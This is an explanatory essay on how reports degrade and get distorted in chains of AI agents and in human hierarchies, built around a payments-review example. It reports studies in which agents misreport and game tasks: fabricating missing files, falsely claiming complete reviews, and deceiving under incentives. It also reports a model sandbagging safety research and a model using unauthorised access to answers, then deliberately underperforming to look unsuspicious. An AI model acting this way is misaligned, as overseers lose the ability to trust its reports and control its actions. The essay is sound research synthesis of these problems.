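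One reason may be that each player started with the previous message and could edit it. About 80% of the edits were additions, and the typical message grew from two sentences to six. Players who did badly changed the message less, so useful advice often remained after a weak player's turn and the next player could recover.

Liu's agents did hardly better when they revised an inherited note, so editing alone doesn't explain the difference. Tessler and colleagues' players had two lives each instead of one, their messages could grow, and their successors started the same game from the same first level. The people who played alone also came from a separate, earlier study. The two experiments therefore don't show that people are better than agents at handing over what they have learned. Liu notes that people could play the same worlds, which would settle the question.

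Hospital handovers show how much the method of passing on information can matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Handover Methods* (2007), Bhabra and colleagues simulated five successive handovers of 12 patients. When staff relied on speech and memory, 2.5% of the information was left at the end. When they also took notes, 85.5% was left, and when they used a printed sheet containing all the information, 99% was left. By the formula, these results correspond to keeping 48%, 97% and 99.8% of the information at each handover.

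The printed sheet worked because nobody had to rewrite it, much as Liu's agents lost nothing when each received the full record. The essential facts about 12 patients fit on a sheet of paper, but a subagent's record is too long for that. A closer equivalent in the payments review would be a short table of findings that the orchestrator passes on unchanged alongside its own summary.

### Drift towards what the agents expect

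The theory of iterated learning explains why a chain might drift in a particular direction. Each learner sees only what the previous learner produced, forms a belief from it, and produces something for the next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) sets out the main result, which is that if the learners follow Bayes' rule, the chain converges on their prior, or what they believed before they saw any evidence.

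Suppose a chain of agents tries to explain why some customers paid twice. Before seeing any evidence, each agent gives a 90% chance that customers clicked the button twice and a 10% chance that the retry code is at fault. The first agent has correctly concluded that the retry code is at fault, but it passes on only one clue. Each clue supports its sender's explanation 80% of the time and the other explanation 20% of the time.

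If the clue points to the retry code, the second agent's probability for double clicks is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

If the clue points to double clicks, the probability that they are the cause is 97%. The second agent picks an explanation at random according to these probabilities and passes on its own clue, and each later agent does the same. The chance that an agent blames the retry code is 25% for the second agent, 13% for the third and 10% for the fourth. After three handoffs, this chance is almost exactly the 10% that an agent would have assigned without any investigation.

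An agent that always chose the most likely explanation would do even worse in this example, because it would blame double clicks whichever clue it received. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines which of these two ways of deciding language models use. The drift can also be fast when there are many more possibilities. In the simple model of language evolution in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), a chain stops learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of possible languages.

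The result holds only if no new evidence enters the chain. Each of Liu's agents added new evidence by playing a life of its own, and the chains kept improving on average. The experiment fits the theory's prediction that evidence gets lost, but it doesn't show where the chain would end up, because Liu didn't test whether the errors in the notes leaned towards what the models already expected.

Telephone games with language models are a more direct test. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts down chains of 50 agents, using six models that are now old, and told the agents to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at the start and the end. If the final values depended little on the starting ones, they counted this as a strong "attractor", meaning a value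 that the texts are pulled towards.

The pull was strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. The end point depended on the model, and looser instructions gave the model's own tendencies more influence, which fits the theory. However, Perez and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do, and they didn't check whether any facts survived.

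Ghafouri and Ferrara found a similar effect on certainty. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, but after 100 handoffs all ten were close to 4.4. The single rewrites that Belem and colleagues studied mostly raised certainty, but these chains also lowered it when it started high. After a long enough chain, a report could therefore describe a double charge seen in three logs and a suspicion in almost the same tone, and the release manager couldn't tell which was which.

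The evidence for drift in facts is more mixed. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate texts from English into another language and back 100 times. When Llama 3.1 8B translated through Thai, a news item about a lorry driver fined after his load wrecked a passing car became one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision and an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage. This looks more like a build-up of translation errors than a drift towards what the model was already likely to write, and Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less Thai.

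A lower temperature and stricter instructions to preserve the meaning both slowed the decline. At a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy in translation through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so current models would probably translate far more accurately.

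Readers may not notice the information a text has lost along a chain of agents. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, people rated texts that had passed through 100 agents as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts after reading them.

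## Agents that report more than they did

Limited space can explain why a report leaves out the time of a duplicate charge, but not why it describes tests that nobody ran. Suppose the bank simulation in the payments review won't start. The retry subagent reads the retry code instead, sees nothing obviously wrong, and reports "Simulated 40 timeouts, no duplicate charges." An accurate report, such as "The simulation would not start, so I only read the code," would have been only a few words longer.

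### A definition that needs no motive

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give a formal definition of such reports. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full history of what the agent did and what happened, and R the agent's final report. A function Φ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, judging by either the history or the report. An agent commits what they call upward deception when

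Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

This holds only if the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the report looks like a success and the history shows a failure. In the example, the goal was to simulate timeouts. The release manager, who sees only the report, would conclude that the subagent simulated them, but the record shows that it didn't.

The formula has no term for motive, so a checker needs only the two verdicts. This helps because nobody has a reliable way to establish what a model intended, but it means the formula also covers innocent mistakes. The inequality still holds if compaction removes the simulation's error message and the subagent then reports success from its own faulty summary. It holds even if the subagent never saw the failure, because τ includes the true state of the environment as well as what the subagent observed.

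The formula also misses false statements that don't change the overall verdict. For example, if a subagent asked to look for defects finds the double charge but exaggerates how many simulations it ran, it still gets a 1 on both sides.

"Deception" usually implies an attempt to make someone believe something false. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition, which requires the agent to misrepresent the situation in pursuit of its objectives. The choice of remedy depends on whether the agent was trying to deceive. An agent that loses track of its work may need better notes, while an agent that hides failures may also learn to get around a check. A release manager who only wants to know whether to trust a report doesn't need to settle why it is wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checks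 for overclaiming without investigating the cause.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Each task had an obstacle that kept the agent from completing it as asked. The prompts didn't encourage lying, and an agent could pass by mentioning the problem or naming the source it had really used. GPT-5 judged the answers.

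| Obstacle | What counted as a false report | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Not reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Not reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
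| There was no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failure | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to be downloaded did not exist | Not reporting the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

*False reports in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.*

Logs often showed that the agents had the information they needed to be honest. In one medical task, the agent searched for a dose of the drug Xarelto, logged that it had found none, and answered with a specific number anyway. This rules out the possibility that the agent never saw the failure, though it doesn't prove that the agent meant to mislead.

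In the download tasks, some agents wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and treated it as the real one. They did this in 22.3% of cases when the download tool was missing and 45.0% when the file didn't exist. These figures exclude any case where the report or the file contained a hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so its rate was 0% when the file didn't exist. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against deception. But GPT-5 failed to report a broken reading tool 62.5% of the time, so whatever it had learned didn't carry over to a very similar failure.

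Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models with high rates of false reporting, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A list of choices usually doesn't include "I couldn't open the file". An orchestrator that asks its subagents to answer "pass" or "fail" creates the same problem, and could reduce it by adding "could not test" as a third option.

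Telling the agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything unusual, also reduced false reports. On the file-reading tasks, the rate fell from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2, and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Even with this instruction, an orchestrator couldn't rely on a report from any of the three models.

### Tasks that can be done but take a lot of work

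Most tools work most of the time, so agents may behave differently in ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench from five reviews that agents could have completed. In one, which closely resembles the running example, the agent has to decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The code has 221 files and four planted defects, including a function that handles several accounts at once but checks authorisation only for the first. The other reviews cover 100 to 519 files, and all the material for each review fits in the context window of every proprietary model tested.

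The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own coding tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this generous standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete reviews, they then reported as follows:

- 52.8% falsely claimed to have covered everything
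- 27.5% didn't mention that anything was missing
- 19.6% admitted the gap

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The prompt asked every agent to explain how it scoped its review, so an agent that did not mention unread files left out information the user had requested.

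Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but the admission gave their users a reason to look further.

An agent can also open a file and still describe something that isn't there. In one review task, Smyth and colleagues asked whether a set of mathematical proofs was ready for approval. In a separate check, they gave a model only a proof with a faulty step. Some reports restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. They also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof. A subagent reading retry code could similarly see a standard-looking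 loop and report how such loops normally behave.

Another 1,200 runs of six models tested the effect of delegation. Half required the agent to use subagents and half forbade it.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

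*The delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues.*

Delegation made the reviews better, and the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But the number of reports in which an agent admitted a gap also fell, from 66 to 12. A release manager who used subagents would get fewer misleading reviews but hardly ever find out when files had gone unread.

This doesn't prove that delegation makes a model less honest. The reviews still incomplete may have had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook, and an orchestrator may have passed on a subagent's claim without checking it. The rise was clear only for the Claude models, because the GPT models misled in over 90% of their incomplete reviews with or without delegation.

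The 67.9% figure probably overstates the problem in typical reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler material didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Reports in everyday use

Yang and colleagues studied ordinary programming work by randomly sampling sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers of public software had agreed to share. They compared 435 work reports with the agents' records. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. Of these reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

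They built their taxonomy from a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The taxonomy has four categories, divided into eleven subtypes.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin passed a test with a simulated client, and the agent told the user it would start normally. It froze. |
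| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound, but no test had isolated that component. |
| Evidence attributed to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was part of a proposed code change, which the project had accepted an hour before the fix existed. |

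*The taxonomy of Yang and colleagues. Some claims belong to more than one category.*

Many of these reports described real work but overstated what it achieved. In one case, the agent combined two versions of the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the change the user wanted to update stayed as it was. Someone who checked only that the tests had passed would have believed the report.

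The shares in the table depend on what users notice. Users quickly notice when a plugin freezes, but they may never count the items on a list. Misreported observations could therefore be more common than the 13.3% share suggests. In a payments review, for example, a subagent could misreport how many timeouts it simulated.

Correcting these reports took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. Some corrections also required more work on the code.

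FaithDetector gives GPT-6 Astra a list of errors taken from the taxonomy. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a simple request, the model caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. For example, only FaithDetector flagged the claim that a page had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button.

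FaithDetector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may contain some of the same errors, and that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a much larger set of 20,574 sessions but counted only problems that a developer had objected to. Of the 16,118 problems they found, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a false claim that a test or an upload had succeeded. This share rose between February 2025 and April 2026.

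The increase in false reports as a share of all problems doesn't necessarily mean that agents made more of them, because the total number of problems per user message fell over the same period. Tang and colleagues found no significant rise in either code editors or command-line tools when they analysed the two separately. Part of the overall increase may come from developers moving to command-line tools, where false reports make up 26.7% of problems, compared with 20.4% in editors.

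AI companies have started to measure this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, the 2026 system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, in which the developer describes the models' abilities and risks, include a score for false completion claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

### Pressure and rewards

The wording of a brief can make false reports much more likely. Xu and colleagues wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions each. One version was neutral, and the other added one of four conditions adapted from theories of human fraud:

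- pressure, such as a warning that the agent may be replaced if it misses a deadline
- incentive, such as a better ranking for a complete result
- opportunity, such as a system that doesn't check the agent's claims
- conflict, such as an instruction to reassess a case but keep the original conclusion

Nine models did both versions, and Claude Fable 5 judged whether they had deceived anyone. The added conditions raised the deception rate by an average of 42 percentage points across models and task types. In tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate rose from 2.2% to 36.8%. In long tasks where new facts arrived along the way, Grok 4.5's rose from 3.1% to 99.6%. A model that reports honestly under a neutral brief may therefore be much less reliable under a badly worded one.

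In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. An orchestrator that promises to rank its subagents by how complete their reviews are may therefore cause more deception than one that threatens to replace them.

Combining the conditions had the opposite effect in a test with Claude Opus 5. When Xu and colleagues went from an incentive alone to all four conditions, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and open refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model often included a safety warning in its response, so it may have recognised the heavier manipulation as an attempt to make it cheat, whereas a single incentive looks more like an ordinary request.

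### Why the rates cannot be compared

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much these rates depend on the method:

- 2.2% of the neutral tool tasks in DecepEval
- 41% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that Sediqin and colleagues regraded (40 of 97)
- 56% of its reviews in OverclaimBench
- 95% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench

The last two figures are based on the same 56 reports. One is their share of all 100 reviews, and the other is their share of the 59 incomplete reviews. For all models together, the headline figure of 80.4% falls to 54.6% when the complete reviews are included.

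The other studies also use different denominators. Every task that Guo and colleagues set contained an obstacle, so the agent had a failure it could hide in every run. Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful if a single claim is wrong, so longer reports are more likely to be counted as unfaithful. The figure from Tang and colleagues is a share of complaints, so it would rise if agents got better at everything except reporting.

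The studies also differ in how they treat omissions. OverclaimBench counts a report as misleading if it fails to mention unread files. Yang and colleagues check only the claims that a report makes, so an agent could pass by not mentioning the files it hadn't read. To find out how often a particular system's reports are false, a release manager would have to measure it on that system's own tasks.

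### Graders that reward apparent success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell whether an agent read all 221 files, "I reviewed all 221 files" gets the same score whether or not it is true. An honest "I reviewed 150 of 221 files" may get a lower score, in which case training discourages it. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims its o3 model made about its own actions.

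In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes models more likely to act on what they believe the grader rewards. They used an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, both from before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then got a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

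The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when invented documents stated that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they stated that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Without any invented documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did with the documents about finishing, which suggests that it may already have expected the grader to reward finishing.

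This is the best evidence for any of the proposed causes, because the researchers changed only what the model believed and measured what it then did. But breaking a promise isn't the same as writing a false report, and o3 is an old model. The version OpenAI released had also received safety training.

OpenAI later tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. This result and GPT-5's uneven results on impossible tasks suggest that the models learned to admit certain kinds of failure without learning to report accurately in general.

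Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't require a bad grader. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, training would not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Agents would report work they hadn't done only later, on tasks that take much more effort. In that case, developers would need longer and more tedious training tasks as well as better graders.

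### Other possible causes

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may not treat failures as important. An error such as "file not found" is often one line in a long context, and nothing stops the agent from continuing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by making the errors more prominent. It also can't be the whole explanation, because nothing was deliberately broken in OverclaimBench. An unread file produces no error message, so an agent has to keep track of what it hasn't opened.

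In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that some reports look like explanations but serve mainly to get approval. An agent might write "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version" because it accurately describes what happened and why, or because it will probably prevent further questions. The wording is the same in both cases, so a reader has to check the surrounding record to tell them apart.

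Each agent in a hierarchy could learn what the agent above it tends to accept, and its mistakes in judging this would add to mistakes at other levels. A retry subagent whose orchestrator always accepts "All checks passed" has little reason to write anything else. Lumbroso supports the argument with examples from his own projects, which he doesn't present as controlled evidence. The argument fits the explanation based on graders, since a grader is also a reader whose approval the agent has learned to get.

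An agent may also gain from misinforming another. In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), two agents explored a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. Only the first agent had the map, and in each round it told the second what four cells were worth. The first agent's main goal was to maximise the team's score, and its secondary goal was to maximise its own.

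Over eight runs of four rounds, 72 of the 128 values the first agent passed on were false. In one round, it reported a cell worth 2 points as worth nothing and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second agent chose the cell worth 1, and the first took the cell worth 2. The team got 3 points, the same as if the agents had swapped cells, so the lie benefited the first agent without hurting the team.

Huang and colleagues didn't run a version without the private goal, so it isn't clear how many of the false values the goal caused. A subagent in a code review normally has no such goal, but an orchestrator could create one by giving the next task to whichever subagent reports the most defects.

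### Weak work that is reported accurately

Comparing a report with the record can't reveal every kind of misreporting. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Højmark and colleagues cite a related case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

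Suppose the retry subagent could easily simulate 40 timeouts but simulates only 4, sees no double charge, and reports exactly that. Every claim in the report matches the record. To notice the problem, the release manager would need to know how thorough the subagent's reviews usually are.

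## Why people in hierarchies distort what they report upward

Psychologists and management researchers were studying incomplete and misleading reports decades before AI agents began writing reports. Suppose people rather than subagents carry out the payments review. Five engineers report to a team lead, who reports to the release manager. The engineer reviewing retries finds the double charge in code the lead wrote, the same week the company is considering the lead for promotion. The report has room for the defect, but the engineer has several reasons to leave it out.

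### Ambition and trust

William Read studied the effect of ambition in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962). Read asked 52 managers and their superiors separately which problems gave the manager the most trouble, and treated agreement within a pair as a sign that the manager had reported accurately. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less the pair tended to agree, especially if the manager didn't trust the superior. The measure is indirect, because a pair may also disagree when the superior doesn't listen.

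Later studies found a less consistent effect of ambition. Barndt (1981) reviewed the early research in *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*. John Athanassiades (1973) found more distortion among ambitious and insecure people in two occupational groups, and less among those who had more freedom in their work. But Charles O'Reilly (1978) found only a weak link with ambition, and a 1977 study of four organisations also concluded that ambition mattered little. By contrast, all four studies in the review that measured trust in the superior linked it to more open or accurate reports. But O'Reilly found that people who trusted their superior still tended to hold back important bad news.

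Experiments give a rough idea of how much people leave out. O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) had participants play managers in a personnel department and pass on information to others above, below or beside them. Participants were more inclined to withhold unfavourable information when reporting upward. According to Barndt, they passed on about 73% of all items and 72% of those that independent judges had marked as important, so importance made almost no difference. In two experiments from a 1977 US Air Force thesis, participants passed on 54% of all items and 63% of the important ones in the first, and 65% and 77% in the second. None of these participants had a real career at stake, and they probably left out some items because they forgot them.

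Superiors' own behavior also seems to affect how accurately subordinates report. *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000) describes a model that Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani tested in 1986. When superiors withheld information, their subordinates distorted and withheld more in return. The influence could also run the other way, since a superior who gets unreliable reports may stop sharing information.

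A more recent survey, *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, asked senior civilian employees of the US Army about their inclination to distort bad news. It found no conclusive link between that inclination and any of four variables, including the quality of the relationship with the superior. People may not admit to distorting reports in a questionnaire, so this result doesn't refute the earlier work, but it is a reason not to treat trust as an established cause.

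### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People also hold back bad news that has nothing to do with their careers. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) that gave this "mum effect" its name. An experimenter told each of 36 participants that another person should phone home, either for good news or for bad news. When that person arrived, 35 of the 36 mentioned the call. Of the participants who knew the news was good, 82% said so, compared with 26% of those who knew it was bad, even though the other person asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

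In a 1972 follow-up, the person who came into the room was either the one the news concerned or a bystander. Participants told the bystander whether the news was good or bad in 85% of cases. All of them told the person it concerned when the news was good, but only half did when it was bad. The retry engineer may similarly find it easy to mention the double charge to a colleague at lunch, but much harder to tell the lead who wrote the code.

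The effect can occur without a face-to-face meeting. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if someone had lost them. Except in Madrid, finders returned fewer of the cards with bad news, but only if the message was important.

Researchers have often explained the mum effect as self-protection, but it can also come from kindness. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine accidentally seeing a close friend's exam result. In the 309 responses analysed, reluctance to share the result averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of being blamed, and fear of looking bad didn't significantly predict it. However, the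 situation was imaginary and involved a friend, and an employee has more to fear from giving bad news to a boss who controls promotions.

A clear duty to report may reduce distortion. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass a vice president's budget decisions on to their subordinates. When the news was bad, the students chose to deliver it in person more often than by phone or memo. But the news was going down the hierarchy, and the study had no comparison group without a duty to report.

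### Silence

Employees can distort what their bosses know by staying silent, which leaves no false statement for anyone to find. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for an MBA. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. The most common subject, which 37.5% mentioned, was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, and 35% mentioned problems with the organisation's processes or performance, or ideas for improving them.

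The most common reason for staying silent was fear of being labeled negatively, for example as a "troublemaker", and of damaging relationships at work. The 85% figure covers any occasion in a person's current job, so it doesn't show what share of problems go unreported. The interviewees had also volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, and people with a relevant experience to describe may have been more likely to sign up.

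In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken summarise their 2000 theory of why silence becomes widespread in organisations. Managers dislike criticism, especially from below, and many assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. They therefore ask for little feedback and react badly to what they get. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless, sometimes on little evidence. If someone who objected to a plan later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two even if they were unrelated. Management may then take the silence for agreement. Morrison and Milliken expect more silence in hierarchies with many levels, because people at the top have less contact with those at the bottom and trust them less.

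This is a theory, not a measured effect, but later work supports one part of it. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes an experiment and two surveys by Morrison and two colleagues, in which feeling powerless played a key part in people's decision to keep quiet.

### Status reports in software projects

Software project managers' status reports to executives are a close human equivalent of an orchestrator's reports. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a study in which 56 experienced project managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so out of every 100 reports, more than 40 made the project look better than it was and fewer than 20 made it look worse. An executive who marks down every report will therefore misjudge a fair number of them.

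Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith surveyed 561 project managers for *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2009). Projects with better reporting performed better, and optimistic bias was associated with worse reporting. A survey can't show that honest reports improve projects, because managers of successful projects have less to hide.

*Biased project status reports* surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on government systems. They were more likely to bias their reports when a project was large or important, or when it lacked controls, so executives may get the least reliable reports on the projects where mistakes do the most harm.

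Audits meant to catch distorted reports can make reporting worse. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes this happening in some projects. Teams thought the auditors were unfair and unhelpful, so they began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and examined the reports more closely, which made the teams more defensive.

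### What a biased sender can credibly say

A release manager who knows that the lead exaggerates can allow for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much information a report can still carry. Their model covers "cheap talk", in which the sender faces no direct penalty for any message and the reader can't check it.

Suppose the new payments service's readiness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the lead knows this number. After reading the lead's report, the release manager decides what share of customers will get the new version at first. The release manager wants this share to equal the readiness, while the lead wants it to be 0.05 higher than the readiness. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual share and the share they wanted.

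If the release manager believed exact figures, a lead with a readiness of 0.50 would report 0.55. The release manager would learn to subtract 0.05, so the lead would report 0.60. Because this escalation would continue, no exact report stays credible.

A vague report can be credible. Let the lead say only "low", "medium" or "high", with a cut at x between the first two and a cut at y between the last two. The release manager responds to each word with the middle of its interval, which is x/2 for "low", (x + y)/2 for "medium" and (y + 1)/2 for "high". For the lead to have no reason to lie, a lead whose project is exactly at a cut must find the two neighbouring words equally good. The share that this lead wants must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

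x + 1/20 = ½ × [x/2 + (x + y)/2]

y + 1/20 = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + 1)/2]

The first equation simplifies to y = 2x + 1/5 and the second to 2y = x + 4/5. Together they give x = 2/15 and y = 7/15.

| Report | Readiness | Share of customers who get the release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

*The most informative credible reports when the lead's bias is 1/20.*

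Each interval is 1/5 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. A fourth interval wouldn't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the full range is only 1. The most favourable word, "high", is also the vaguest, covering more than half of all possible projects. "Low" is fairly precise, because a lead who wants a bigger release has little reason to say it falsely.

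With these three words, the release manager's typical error (the root mean square) is 0.126, compared with 0.289 without any report. As the bias grows, fewer words remain credible, and at 1/4 or more none do. Less informative outcomes are also possible at any bias, including one in which the release manager ignores everything the lead says. On average, both the lead and the release manager would do better if the lead could make a binding promise to report the exact figure.

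### Adding a level of management

Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada extended the model in *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013) to chains where each person hears only the message from the person before and may want to influence the final decision. As long as nobody chooses messages at random, adding people to the chain never gets more information through, and their order makes no difference.

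Suppose the lead's report goes through a department head who also wants a bigger release. The head doesn't know the exact readiness, so the head can exaggerate only by a whole category. When the head hears "low", passing it on leads to a share of 0.07, while changing it to "medium" leads to 0.30. The change overshoots the share the head wants by too much to be worthwhile unless the head's bias is more than 7/60 (about 0.117). A head with the same bias as the lead therefore passes on all three words unchanged.

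With a bias of 0.15, the head would report "low" as "medium", and the release manager could no longer rely on either word. Only two credible categories would remain, with a cut at 0.4, and the typical error would rise to 0.153. Ten heads in a row who each had a bias below 0.117 would do no damage. In this model, the most biased person in the chain therefore limits how precise the report can be, and self-interested distortion doesn't build up from level to level as losses from repeated summarising do.

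If people do choose messages at random, a chain can sometimes carry more information than a direct conversation, because noise added by someone in the middle can make exaggerating less attractive to the sender. These results all assume that everyone knows everyone else's bias and works out the consequences correctly, but in a real company the release manager may not know how badly the lead wants a promotion.

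### Body counts and hamlet ratings

The US Army in Vietnam had no front line to show whether it was winning, so it counted enemy dead. Units in the field reported the counts, and their headquarters added them up and sent the totals to Saigon and Washington. A high count helped an officer's career, and usually nobody above the unit had seen the bodies.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the army generals who had held commands in Vietnam for *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who answered, 61% said that units often inflated the enemy body count, and only 2% considered it a valid measure of progress. One blamed the exaggeration on senior leaders' intense interest in the figures. Guenter Lewy's *America in Vietnam* (1978) reports that Defense Department officials thought the totals should be reduced by 30%. Such a correction may improve the total, but it can't show which units reported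 honestly.

The US Army recognised the problem during the Vietnam War. In 1970 the Army War College questioned several hundred officers for its *Study on Military Professionalism*. The study described a typical commander as ambitious, soon to move to another post, "determined to submit acceptably optimistic reports", and too busy to listen to subordinates. Accurate information would therefore have had trouble even reaching the commander.

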